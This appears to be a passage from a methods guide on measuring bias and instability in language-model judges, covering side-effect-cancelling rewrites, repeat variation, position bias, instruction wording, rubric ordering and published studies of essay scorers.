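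Some of the substantive edits failed as well. The annotators confirmed the intended effect in 246 of 288 cases. The least successful type of edit, restating a single observation as a general truth, worked in only 26 of 45 cases. In most of the other 19, the annotators agreed that the claim hadn't really changed.

These results cast doubt on some published tests that use supposedly neutral edits. A perfect judge would have changed its verdict on about two-thirds of the items in the early batch of padding, and a tester who trusted the labels would have called it badly biased. Dev and colleagues' test for length bias includes "an expanded version with additional explanation", but a student essay with additional explanation may well deserve a higher mark. Judges may still be biased towards length, but a tester can't measure that bias with an edit that might also improve the essay.

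### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) accept that a model's edits will have side effects and set up the comparison so that these cancel out. They designed the method for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, but it works for any judge that gives scores. To measure how much a formal register affects the score, a tester would take the following steps.

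1. Take a text and record whether it is formal or informal.
2. Ask a language model to switch the register and change nothing else.
3. Give the model its own rewrite and ask it to switch the register back.
4. Have the judge score both rewrites, and subtract the informal one's score from the formal one's. The original's score plays no part.

Suppose a judge gives the informal school-day paragraph 60 out of 100 and a formal rewrite 68. The eight-point gap reflects both formality and corrections, because the rewriting model also fixed "is tired" and "dont". When it makes the text informal again, the errors stay fixed, and this version scores 66. Both rewrites have correct grammar, so the two-point difference between them is the effect of formality, and the other six points came from the corrections.

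In general, let $x_i'$ be the first rewrite of text $x_i$ and $x_i''$ the rewrite of that rewrite. Let $w_i$ be 1 if the original has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. With the criterion fixed, the estimated effect over $n$ texts is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = \begin{cases} J(x_i'') - J(x_i') & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ J(x_i') - J(x_i'') & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

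Reber and colleagues prove that this average is correct, apart from random error, under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and the score must be the sum of a part that depends on the attribute and a part that depends on the side effects. The subtraction then removes the second part, because its average is the same in both rewrites.

Both assumptions can fail. A model that makes a text informal may add slang or mistakes that it would never add when making a text formal. The score may not be a simple sum either. If a judge dislikes informality only in texts with bad grammar, comparing the rewrites won't reveal this, because the model has cleaned up the grammar in both versions.

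Side effects can also build up. Suppose the side effects of the first pass add $s_1$ points to an informal text's score and those of the second add another $s_2$. If $\tau$ is the true effect of formality, comparing the original with the first rewrite gives $\tau + s_1$, and comparing the two rewrites gives $\tau - s_2$. Rewriting twice therefore helps only if the second pass has smaller side effects than the first. This is plausible for typos, since a model can correct each one only once. For changes in how certain the text sounds, it depends on the material. *From 'May' to 'Is'* reports that most of the shift in scientific writing happened in the first rewrite, while in medical texts the shift grew with each rewrite.

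Reber and colleagues tested the method by measuring whether starting a film review with a vowel changes the score a reward model gives it. It shouldn't, so they knew the true effect was about zero. They then added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. A review starting "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also fixed the typos unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o put the "It was" back, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the vowel appear to lower the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Over the whole set, the error of the single-rewrite method grew with more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

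With real reward models, the double rewrite also showed a much smaller effect of length than a comparison of existing long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of comparing existing answers.

Rewriting a text twice doesn't fix a bad first edit. When asked to rewrite a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead. When asked to reverse the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then reverse it back, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues found such cases by reading the rewrites, and concede that judging a rewrite's quality is still subjective.

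Later work has added a second check. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) start with two answers to the same question, one of which a reward model scores higher, and a proposed reason for the difference, such as a feature of the higher-scoring answer. They add the feature to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. They count the explanation as confirmed only if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the higher-scoring answer's score falls. If rewriting alone improved every text, any feature would pass the first test but fail the second. For one reward model, GPT-4o's proposed explanations passed the first test 46% of the time and both tests 36% of the time. This procedure confirms the direction of an effect but, unlike the double rewrite, doesn't give an estimate of its size that is free of side effects.

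### Editing in opposite directions

Another way to remove side effects is to edit each text in both directions and compare the two edited versions. Li and colleagues did this with the research papers in their study. For each aspect of presentation, a model wrote one version that raised it and another that lowered it, both from the same original. If rewriting adds $s$ points whatever the direction, the two versions' scores change by $a + s$ and $-b + s$, where $a$ is the gain from raising the aspect and $b$ is the loss from lowering it. Subtracting the second change from the first cancels $s$ and leaves $a + b$.

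Comparing opposite edits is useful because both can raise scores. When the model drew attention to a paper's contributions, the overall score rose by an average of 0.19 points. When it blended them into the narrative instead, the score rose by 0.05. The difference of 0.14 points shows a small preference for drawing attention to the contributions. Someone who had tried only the second version might have concluded that reviewers prefer modesty.

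Each version goes through the model only once, so side effects can't build up as they can in a double rewrite. The method still assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions. It also measures the difference between two extremes, so a tester who wants to know what polishing does to an ordinary essay needs the double rewrite or a cleaner edit.

### Checking the edited versions

Automatic checks take little effort, so it makes sense to run them first. When a program detected that a rewrite had damaged a paper's citations, mathematics or code, Li and colleagues had the model repair it, and they discarded papers it couldn't repair. A script can also compare the numbers in both versions, though a rewrite that wrongly said late arrivals rose from 17 to 41 would pass if the original contained the same two numbers.

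Length is also easy to check. Chen and colleagues asked for edited sentences within 10% of the original length. Their automatic checks rejected 24.2% of all edits before any annotator saw them, mostly for breaking this limit.

Checking that an edit has preserved the meaning takes a reader, and most researchers use another language model. It should be neither the model that made the edit nor the one being tested as a judge. A model that treats "often" and "always" as interchangeable could swap them, approve the change and then ignore it when judging. Chen and colleagues used a different family of models for each of the three jobs. Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o mini make the edits and Gemini 3 Pro check them, but their four judges included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belong to the same two families.

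A separate checker can still miss changes in meaning. Kaliutau planted one overstatement in each of 80 passages, for example by changing "roughly" to "exactly", and asked four models whether the meaning was the same. In a second version, Gemma 4 31B, one of the four, had also reworded everything except the sentence with the overstatement. The models wrongly approved this version 23 to 60 percentage points more often, depending on the model. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" but still approved the passage. Checkers are therefore less reliable on full paraphrases, which are the edits that most need checking.

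Adding a short checklist to the instructions helped a lot. When the models were told to check details such as qualifications, frequency, scope and causal claims, three of the four approved at most one faulty passage each. The fourth, Gemma, was checking its own rewrites and approved 19 of 80. Kaliutau didn't test whether the checklist also leads models to reject good paraphrases.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) suggests that strict checking can be wasteful. Its screening of edited restaurant reviews raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%. It rejected 84% of the edits that human labelers had marked as failed, but also half of the correct ones. The edits that pass may be the mildest, which would make a judge look steadier than it is.

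Checking works better when the text has a fixed answer, which an essay lacks. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a model checked 2,400 edited test questions and found only five whose answers had changed, and it agreed with human annotators 94% of the time. A checker may also approve an edited copy because little of it has changed, so *perturber* reports the amount of changed text next to each same-meaning rate.

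Finally, people should read a sample of the edits, preferably without knowing which version is the original. Dev and colleagues' tool lets a reviewer accept, correct or reject each edit. They corrected 14 of 16 records of AI agents at work that a model had altered to break the rules, but none of the edited student essays, of which there were only ten for each kind of edit. If a share $p$ of edits is faulty, a reviewer who reads $n$ of them will find no fault with probability $(1-p)^n$. For ten edits, this probability is 5% when $p$ is 26%, so a clean sample of ten is compatible with a quarter of the edits being faulty. To rule out a faulty share above 5% with the same confidence, the reviewer would have to read about 60 edits of each kind without finding a fault.

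## Measuring the effect of an edit against the judge's own variation

To separate the effect of an edit from the judge's own variation, the tester submits the original and the edited copy several times each, in equal numbers. The tester then checks whether scores differ more between versions than between runs on the same version.

A judge's verdicts can vary widely even when the texts are unedited. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to each of 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with nothing changed. On average, 21.2% of the outcomes (a win for one model, a win for the other, or a tie) changed from one run to the next. Someone who had polished one model's answers between runs might have attributed all of those changes to the polishing.

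### Repeating the measurement

The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix the model version, the instruction, the rubric and the settings.
2. Submit each original several times, starting a new conversation each time.
3. Submit its edited copy the same number of times, alternating with the original.
4. Average the scores for each version and subtract the original's average from the copy's.

Using a new conversation for each score keeps the judge from seeing its earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that showing a judge a previous score makes the next one less independent. Alternating between originals and edited copies protects the test against updates to the model. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity* that providers sometimes make these updates without announcing them. If a tester scored all the originals in May and all the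 edited copies in August, an update in June could look like an effect of the edit. Norman and colleagues also switched off caching, which makes any judge look perfectly consistent because the service stores its first reply and returns it whenever the same request arrives again.

Most models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words. Setting it to zero doesn't always remove the variation in a judge's scores. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models score answers from the Thai bar exam three times each at temperature zero. Agreement across the three runs, where 1 is perfect, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. For essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes between 38% and 100% of the repeat variation, depending on the judge, to a temperature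 of 0.7. Average scores hardly differed between the two settings. A tester should use the temperature the judge will have in practice.

### Calculating the effect

Let $\bar J(x_i)$ be the judge's average score for the original of text $i$ over the repeated runs, and $\bar J(Tx_i)$ its average for the edited copy. The change for that text, and the mean paired change over $n$ texts, are

$$D_i = \bar J(Tx_i) - \bar J(x_i), \qquad \bar D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i.$$

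A judge can respond to an edit even if the mean change in score is zero. If half the essays gain a point and the other half lose one, the mean change is zero, but every essay's score has changed. When Yorke changed the judge's instructions to put factual accuracy first, the overall score moved by only 0.49 points out of 100, but 26.9% of the individual outcomes changed, 6.7 percentage points more than reruns would explain.

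To compare judges that use different scales, the tester can divide the mean change by a standard deviation $s$, which gives the effect size $d = \bar D/s$. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the originals' scores, $d$ measures the edit's effect relative to the differences between essays. It therefore depends on the choice of essays, and the same mean change gives a $d$ twice as large when the standard deviation of the originals' scores is half as large. Some researchers instead use the standard deviation of the changes $D_i$, which gives a different $d$, so testers should report which $s$ they used.

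The flip rate is the share of texts whose verdict changes after the edit. With several runs per version, the tester compares every run on the original with every run on the copy and averages the results. The excess flip rate then removes the flips that happen without any edit:

$$E = F_{\text{edit}} - \frac{F_{\text{original}} + F_{\text{copy}}}{2}.$$

Here $F_{\text{edit}}$ is the flip rate between the two versions, $F_{\text{original}}$ is the flip rate between runs on the same original, and $F_{\text{copy}}$ is the flip rate between runs on the same copy.

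For a judge that only passes or fails essays, a little algebra shows what $E$ measures. Suppose the judge passes the original with probability $p$ and the copy with probability $q$. A run on the original and a run on the copy disagree with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two runs on the original disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two on the copy with probability $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of these two from the disagreement between versions leaves

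$$E = (p-q)^2.$$

The excess flip rate squares the change in each essay's chance of passing, so small changes look tiny. If an edit raises every essay's chance from 40% to 50%, ten more essays in every hundred pass, but the excess flip rate is only 1%. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gives the equivalent formula for verdicts with more than two levels.

The tester has to rerun the judge on the edited copy as well as the original. Subtracting only $F_{\text{original}}$ would leave $(q-p)(1-2p)$, which is zero for an essay with an even chance of passing, even if the edit makes it pass every time. The choice of baseline made a big difference when Yorke switched to shorter instructions, which asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other requests. The excess was 20.5 percentage points against reruns of the usual instructions, 36.0 against reruns of the shorter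 ones, and 28.2 against the average of the two.

A flip rate also treats all changes of verdict alike. The shorter instructions changed 41.6% of outcomes, but the winner changed in only 4.0% of cases, and the other changes were into or out of a tie. The flip rate also depends on how many levels the scale has. A judge that scores out of 100 may rarely give a text the same score twice, so nearly every verdict flips, whereas a pass/fail judge's verdicts flip mainly on texts near the pass mark.

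Finally, the tester needs to know how much the result depends on the particular essays in the test. To estimate this with a bootstrap interval, the tester draws a new sample from the original essays with replacement, so some essays appear more than once and others not at all. The tester recalculates the mean change, repeats the process thousands of times (Yorke used 20,000 draws), and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. All of an essay's scores have to stay together in each sample, because repeated scores for one essay aren't independent evidence about the edit. If several essays come from the same student, the tester should draw students instead.

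### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a tester polishes 100 essays and has a judge score the strength of argument in the original and polished versions four times each, on a scale from 1 to 6. Repeated scores of the same version have a standard deviation of 0.5. Polishing raises the score by 0.25 on average, and the changes for individual essays have a standard deviation of 0.60.

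The standard error of the mean change is $0.60/\sqrt{100} = 0.06$. The 95% interval is $0.25 \pm 1.96 \times 0.06$, or about 0.13 to 0.37, and a bootstrap would give nearly the same range. If the essays' scores have a standard deviation of 1, $d$ is 0.25. Dividing the mean change by the standard deviation of the changes, 0.60, would give 0.42 instead.

The interval excludes zero, so polishing raises the judge's scores for argument. Whether the judge fails the test depends on the tolerance. It fails at a tolerance of 0.1, because the whole interval is above that, but the result is inconclusive at 0.3, which lies inside the interval.

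The changes vary more from essay to essay than the judge's repeat variation can explain. Averaging four scores reduces the variance due to repeat variation from $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to $0.0625$, and subtracting one such average from another doubles it to 0.125. If polishing had the same effect on every essay, the changes would have a variance of about 0.125, but their actual variance is $0.60^2 = 0.36$. The remaining 0.235 comes from differences in how the edit affects each essay, and these effects have a standard deviation of 0.48. If they are normally distributed around 0.25, polishing lowers the score of about 30% of the essays. The tester should read some of those to find out whether the edit damaged them.

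More runs on the same essays would reduce only the repeat variation. The table shows what other designs would achieve with the same judge.

| Essays | Runs per version | Total submissions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 800 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 40 | 8,000 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 2 | 800 | 0.049 |
| 400 | 1 | 800 | 0.043 |

Doubling the number of essays and halving the runs reduces the standard error slightly more than making ten times as many submissions. A single run per version gives the smallest standard error, but then the tester can't tell variation between repeat runs from real differences between essays. Two runs per version on 200 essays is a good compromise if somebody has time to check 200 edits.

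A small test can also miss a real effect. With a standard error of 0.06, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true mean change of $2.8 \times 0.06$, or about 0.17, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller change. Bellibatlu and colleagues call 36 of the 87 results in JudgeSense uninformative, rather than evidence of no effect, because they were smaller than the test could reliably detect. To claim that a judge ignores an edit, a tester needs an interval that lies entirely within the tolerance.

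### Essays chosen for their low scores

Essays picked for a low first score tend to score higher the next time even if the edit does nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. An edit can therefore seem to work when it is tried only on weak essays, which may seem a natural choice because they have the most room to improve.

Suppose the essays in the example have long-run average scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The tester scores each one once and picks those that got a 2. Some of them really deserve a 2, but more of them are slightly better essays that had an unlucky run than worse essays that had a lucky one, because essays near the mean are more common. The expected score on the next run is

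$$3.5 + \frac{1^2}{1^2+0.5^2}\,(2-3.5) = 2.3.$$

These essays gain 0.3 points without any edit, which is more than polishing added in the example. Picking them by the average of four scores would shrink this false gain to about 0.09.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) describes an experiment with this risk. The experiment took research papers that all three AI reviewers had scored below 6, had them revised, and resubmitted them. The average score from GPT-5.5, one of the reviewers, rose from 4.992 to 5.294. If the 4.992 average comes from the same scores used to select the papers, part of the rise would have happened without the revisions.

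An independent baseline removes this selection effect. The tester uses the first score only to pick the essays, then scores the originals again alongside the edited copies. An essay that scored too low by chance the first time is no more likely than any other to do so again, so the selection doesn't bias the new scores for either the original or the copy. The difference between them estimates the effect of the edit on essays of that kind.

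The same error can arise without any selection, when a tester plots each essay's change against its first score. Essays with low first scores will seem to gain and those with high first scores will seem to lose. Yorke avoided this error when testing whether close decisions are the least stable. He used one run to measure how strongly the judge preferred an answer and separate runs to count how often the outcome changed. With unchanged instructions, the outcome changed for 43.4% of the prompts where the judge had shown no preference, and for about 5% of those where its preference was strongest.

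### The order of the two texts

A tester can also ask the judge to compare the original directly with its edited copy. This can reveal differences too small to change a score, but the order of the two texts may affect the judge's choice more than the edit does.

@LechMazur (2026) had judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The median model reversed its choice in 45% of the decisive cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. A judge choosing at random would reverse itself half the time, so random choice alone could explain the median figure. It can't easily explain 66%, which suggests that GPT-5.4 was often choosing a story by its position.

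The order in which a judge sees two texts affects its choice most when the texts are close in quality, as matched versions nearly always are. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small models compare 200 student essays in pairs. When the order was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept its choice for 84% of the pairs that human markers had placed furthest apart, but for only 62% of the closest ones. They argue that these reversals do little harm when the aim is to rank many essays. Gemma-3-4B kept its choice for only 34% of all pairs, yet its ranking agreed with the human marks about as well as GPT-5.4-mini's. This offers little reassurance for an edit test, where nearly all the pairs are close.

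Estimates of how much answer order affects judges vary widely. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers, with built-in reasoning switched off, and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. When the answers were swapped, the median judge reversed its choice in 9% of cases on one set of questions and 17% on a harder set. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik) found an order bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, far smaller than their preference for one style of formatting over another. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports an average error of 31.4% after a swap for eight judges comparing chatbot answers that contained advertising.

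Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B, which had the largest bias in Norman and colleagues' test, reliably preferred the same position, with a repeat reliability of 0.992.

A correction borrowed from another study won't work either, because the direction of the position bias can depend on the material. When GPT-5.4-mini's choices for the two orders conflicted, it had picked whichever text came first 97% of the time when judging which school text was easier to understand, but 3% of the time when judging student essays. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second text in *BayesJudge* (2026) and the first in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026).

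The tester therefore has to counterbalance by having the judge compare every pair in both orders. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a guide to software for comparing writing samples, describes a simple method. The tester builds one set of pairs in which the order alternates and a second set with every pair reversed, then runs both.

Suppose the edited copy wins in both orders for 30 pairs out of 100, the original wins in both orders for 10, and whichever text comes second wins for the other 60. The copy would win 90% of comparisons if it always came second, but 30% if it always came first. Counting each split decision as half a win for the copy gives it 60%.

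Counterbalancing removes the advantage of a position, but the result can still understate how well the judge distinguishes the texts. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in quality that the judge perceives and $\beta$ the pull of the favoured position. In a standard model of paired comparisons, the better text's share of wins over both orders is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\Delta+\beta)+\sigma(\Delta-\beta)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

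With $\Delta = 1$ and no order effect, the better text wins 73% of the time. With an order effect of $\beta = 3$, it wins only 55%, although the judge detects the same difference in quality. *OSCAR* (2026) makes this point and estimates each judge's order effect separately from its sensitivity to quality. If a judge has a strong order effect, a weak result in an edit test may therefore mean that position hid the effect of the edit.

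The order of the candidates can also corrupt a test without anyone noticing. An earlier version of JudgeSense, which Bellibatlu and colleagues have since withdrawn, always put the correct candidate first, so a judge that ignored both texts and answered "A" every time would have looked perfect.

### The wording of the instruction

Resubmitting the same text with the same instruction shows how much the judge varies, but not whether rewording the instruction would change its verdict. JudgeSense, which first appeared in April 2026, measures the effect of rewording. It covers 880 items in four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing which of two passages better answers a query, and choosing which of two responses people preferred. Each item comes with two instructions meant to ask for the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?"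 and "Is the following statement accurate?"

Bellibatlu and colleagues run each judge on every item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instruction. They subtract the judge's agreement with itself under the same wording from its agreement across the two wordings. A negative result means rewording the instruction reduced agreement more than repeating it did. They tested 25 judges, none from OpenAI.

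| Task | Change in agreement due to rewording |
|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary (1 to 5) | −0.181 |
| Truth of a statement | −0.057 |
| Preferred response | −0.045 |
| More relevant passage | −0.034 |

Seven of the judges came from one company, and models from the same company tend to share weaknesses. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show a loss above 0.02, the smallest they consider meaningful, only for coherence and truth.

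Much of the large figure for coherence comes from the five-point scale. Merging the five levels into two, high and low, shrank the figure from −0.181 to −0.074. Most disagreements on the five-point scale were also only one point wide. A judge that marks out of five is therefore likely to produce more flips than a pass/fail judge, even if both are equally accurate.

The averages above leave out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time, because repeat variation can hide an effect. For example, rewording lowered the agreement of one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash on coherence by only 0.002, but that judge agreed with itself just 63% of the time, so its agreement had little room to fall. When Claude Haiku 4.5 ran inside an agent program that gave it 50 items at a time, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684. The apparent effect of rewording also fell,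 from 0.206 to 0.124, which made the judge look less sensitive to rewording even though its verdicts had become less stable.

Nobody independently checked whether the paired instructions in JudgeSense call for the same judgment. If "accurate" sets a slightly different standard from "factually correct", a judge could reasonably answer differently.

In an edit test, the judge gets the same instruction for both versions of the essay, so if its wording lowers both scores equally, the difference between them stays the same. The edit might still have a different effect under another wording. Running the test with two or three equivalent instructions shows whether it does, and averaging across them can also make the scores more consistent.

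### The order and labels of the rubric's levels

Rubrics usually list their levels from lowest to highest and number them. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested whether these conventions affect the scores. They gave five judges the same responses with the levels in ascending, descending or random order, and then with letter grades or Roman numerals instead of the digits 1 to 5. For each version of the rubric, they calculated how well the judge's scores correlated with human scores or with GPT-4.1's.

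The smallest judge, Qwen3-8B, was the most affected. On one set of 320 responses, its correlation with GPT-4.1's scores was 0.664 with the usual rubric, 0.550 with descending levels and 0.514 with levels in random order. GPT-4o changed much less. Its correlation with human scores on a set of 2,780 responses rose from 0.569 to 0.585 with descending levels and to 0.596 with levels in random order.

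Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional rubrics, such as descending levels, with large models, but their evidence is mixed. Descending levels raised GPT-4o's correlation with GPT-4.1's scores on two of the four datasets and lowered it on the other two. Many of the differences are only 0.01 or 0.02, and the researchers don't report how much the correlations change when the judge repeats the scoring with the same rubric. They set the temperature to zero to make the scoring deterministic, but the bar-exam results show that scores can still vary at that setting. The 0.15 drop for Qwen3-8B is probably too large to come from this variation, but the small gains for GPT-4o could.

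A correlation can also miss a change that matters to students. If switching to letter grades made a judge score every essay one level lower, the correlation would stay the same. Li, Dou and colleagues therefore also looked at how often each judge gave each score. Reordering or relabelling the levels changed these distributions only slightly for every judge except Qwen3-8B.

Adding a sample answer with a score had a much larger effect. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give the response a similar score. A tester who includes a scored sample in the instruction should therefore use the same one for both versions of the essay, and repeat the test with a sample that has a different score.

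## Testing judges of student writing

Shuffling an essay's sentences destroys its structure, so a scorer that measures structure should lower the essay's mark. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, using high-school essays and three automated scorers that predate chat models. Shuffling the sentences changed the scores by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for MANN and 3% for a scorer built on BERT, an early language model. About half of the changed scores went up. Shuffling individual words had similar effects.

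Two experts in language testing compared samples of the edited essays with the originals. They agreed every time that a shuffled essay deserved a lower score, and often commented that they could no longer understand it.

All three systems agreed well with human markers on ordinary essays, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.78. To find out why, Singla and colleagues calculated how much each word contributed to a score. When they deleted the least important quarter of the words, the BERT scorer kept at least 95% of its agreement with human marks. They concluded that the systems treat an essay as a bag of words. This works on ordinary essays because the well-organized ones usually contain good words too.

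### Shuffling essays for chat models

Few researchers have repeated the experiment with chat models. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) ran the closest test in *Beyond Agreement*. They edited 1,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and had several models score them from 1 to 5. The table shows the average change in score for DeBERTa, which they trained on graded essays, and for three chat models that received only instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo date from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024.

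| Edit | DeBERTa | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the sentences within each paragraph | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Shuffle the sentences of the whole essay | −0.06 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.19 |
| Misspell 30% of the words in half the sentences | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Correct all the errors | +0.99 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Use harder words and more complex sentences | +0.33 | +0.27 | +0.66 | +1.19 |

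The shuffling affected the chat models' scores but hardly affected DeBERTa's, even though DeBERTa agreed much more closely with human markers (a kappa of 0.74, against 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo). Agreement with human markers was therefore a poor guide to which scorer was sensitive to structure.

GPT-4 Turbo still took off nearly three times as much for misspelling about one word in seven as for scrambling the entire essay. This may be the wrong priority, but Wang and colleagues didn't have people mark the shuffled essays, so nobody knows how far the scores should have fallen. Some learners' essays have little structure to lose. In one example from the paper, a student explains a plan to open a shoe shop in a few loosely connected sentences, and the shuffled version is about as easy to follow as the original.

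A newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, also responds to shuffling to some degree. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) reports that damaging a text's coherence moved the model's predictions towards the word "incoherent", compared with a harmless paraphrase. The texts weren't student essays and the model wasn't marking them, so this shows only that the model can detect the damage. It is still unclear whether current judges deduct enough marks for it.

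Singla et al. and Wang et al. also shuffled only sentences and words. Moving whole paragraphs would be a harder test, because each paragraph would still read well and only the overall argument would get worse.

### A scorer designed to ignore writing skill

Walsh and Ivan tested a more recent system for the opposite fault, responding to things that shouldn't count. Their scorer for personal and professional skills uses models from the GPT-5 series, which OpenAI began releasing in August 2025, to look for particular features in an answer, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict. A regression fitted to human ratings then converts these features into a score from 1 to 5. They designed the system to ignore spelling, grammar and organization.

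They began by padding 545 student answers in four ways.

| Added text | Average words | Average score | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | |
| A second copy of the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill under test | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A sentence restating the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

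Repeating the answer lowered the score, a big change from older scorers. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, tested the same repetition on a DeBERTa model trained to mark essays. Its scores rose by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6, according to Walsh and Ivan.

The stock phrase was the only padding that raised scores. Part of the gain may be deserved, since the phrase gives some information about how the student would behave, but a student could memorize it and use it in every answer. The standard deviation of the scores also fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such phrase and recommend testing more, alone and in combination.

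In the spelling test, scores fell sharply only when random changes affected more than a third of the characters. The effect size stayed between −0.11 and 0.09 at error rates up to 30% and reached −1.28 at 50%. Walsh and Ivan illustrate the 30% rate with one of their own sentences: "These esflts indicape that ofur ecsrind sytv ails rnobstOo speloiVg errgprs." (The original reads "These results indicate that our scoring system is robust to spelling errors.") Few students write this badly, so the system probably copes with ordinary misspellings. But with 10% of the characters altered, the average score rose by 0.10 points, although random typos can't have improved the answers. Walsh and Ivan don't report scoring the same answers twice, so it's hard to tell how much of this small change is just variation between scoring runs.

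Walsh and Ivan also had GPT-5 mini rewrite the answers at different reading levels, using a formula based on word and sentence length. The originals averaged grade 10.5. Rewrites at about grade 3 scored 0.22 points lower (d = −0.19), and rewrites at about grade 13 scored 0.11 points higher (d = 0.10). Walsh and Ivan consider these effects very small or negligible. One answer got a 4.6 both in its original form and when rewritten at a second-grade level.

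The simplest rewrites average 42 words, against 54 for the originals, so some of their lower score may reflect missing content. The rewrites at grades 7.6 and 13.2 are fairer to compare because they are almost equally long, and the harder ones scored 0.12 points higher. The system therefore seems to score sophisticated prose slightly higher, but the effect is far weaker than the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3. Those models were scoring a language exam, where a wide vocabulary is supposed to earn marks.

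A scorer that ignored nearly everything could get results like these, so Walsh and Ivan checked for this by pairing each answer with the wrong question. The average score dropped from 3.11 to 2.38 when the new question tested the same skill, and to 1.69 when it tested a different one. So the system responds to content, although it doesn't always give an irrelevant answer the lowest score.

The results are encouraging, but they come from one system, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test.

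### Judges that mark down informal and non-native English

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) reached a much less encouraging conclusion in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three edited versions of each answer, 180 in total. One version had grammar and spelling errors, one used informal language, and one used phrasing typical of non-native speakers, such as "2x is becoming 8" in a mathematics answer.

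Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) and Qwen 2.5 72B (September 2024), graded everything from 1 to 10. The instructions told them to judge only whether the content was correct and not to penalize grammar, spelling, informal language or non-standard English, but the essays still lost points.

| Edit to the essays | Points lost, Llama 3.3 | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
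| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

The same edits had almost no effect on scores for the programming answers and little effect on scores for the mathematics answers. The only statistically significant drop outside the essays was 0.40 points, when Qwen graded mathematics answers with non-native phrasing.

Jadhav and colleagues call this a "subjectivity gradient", meaning that the more a task depends on overall judgment, the more style affects the grade. That's plausible, but the mathematics results support it only weakly. Both models gave nearly every mathematics answer close to full marks, and their scores were essentially uncorrelated with the human scores, which ranged from 7 to 10. The models' scores reflected neither real differences between the answers nor differences in style.

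The penalty for non-native phrasing is the most worrying result, because it would fall on the same students every time. A student can fix spelling errors with a spell-checker, but unusual phrasing is harder to remove, and the student may not know it's there.

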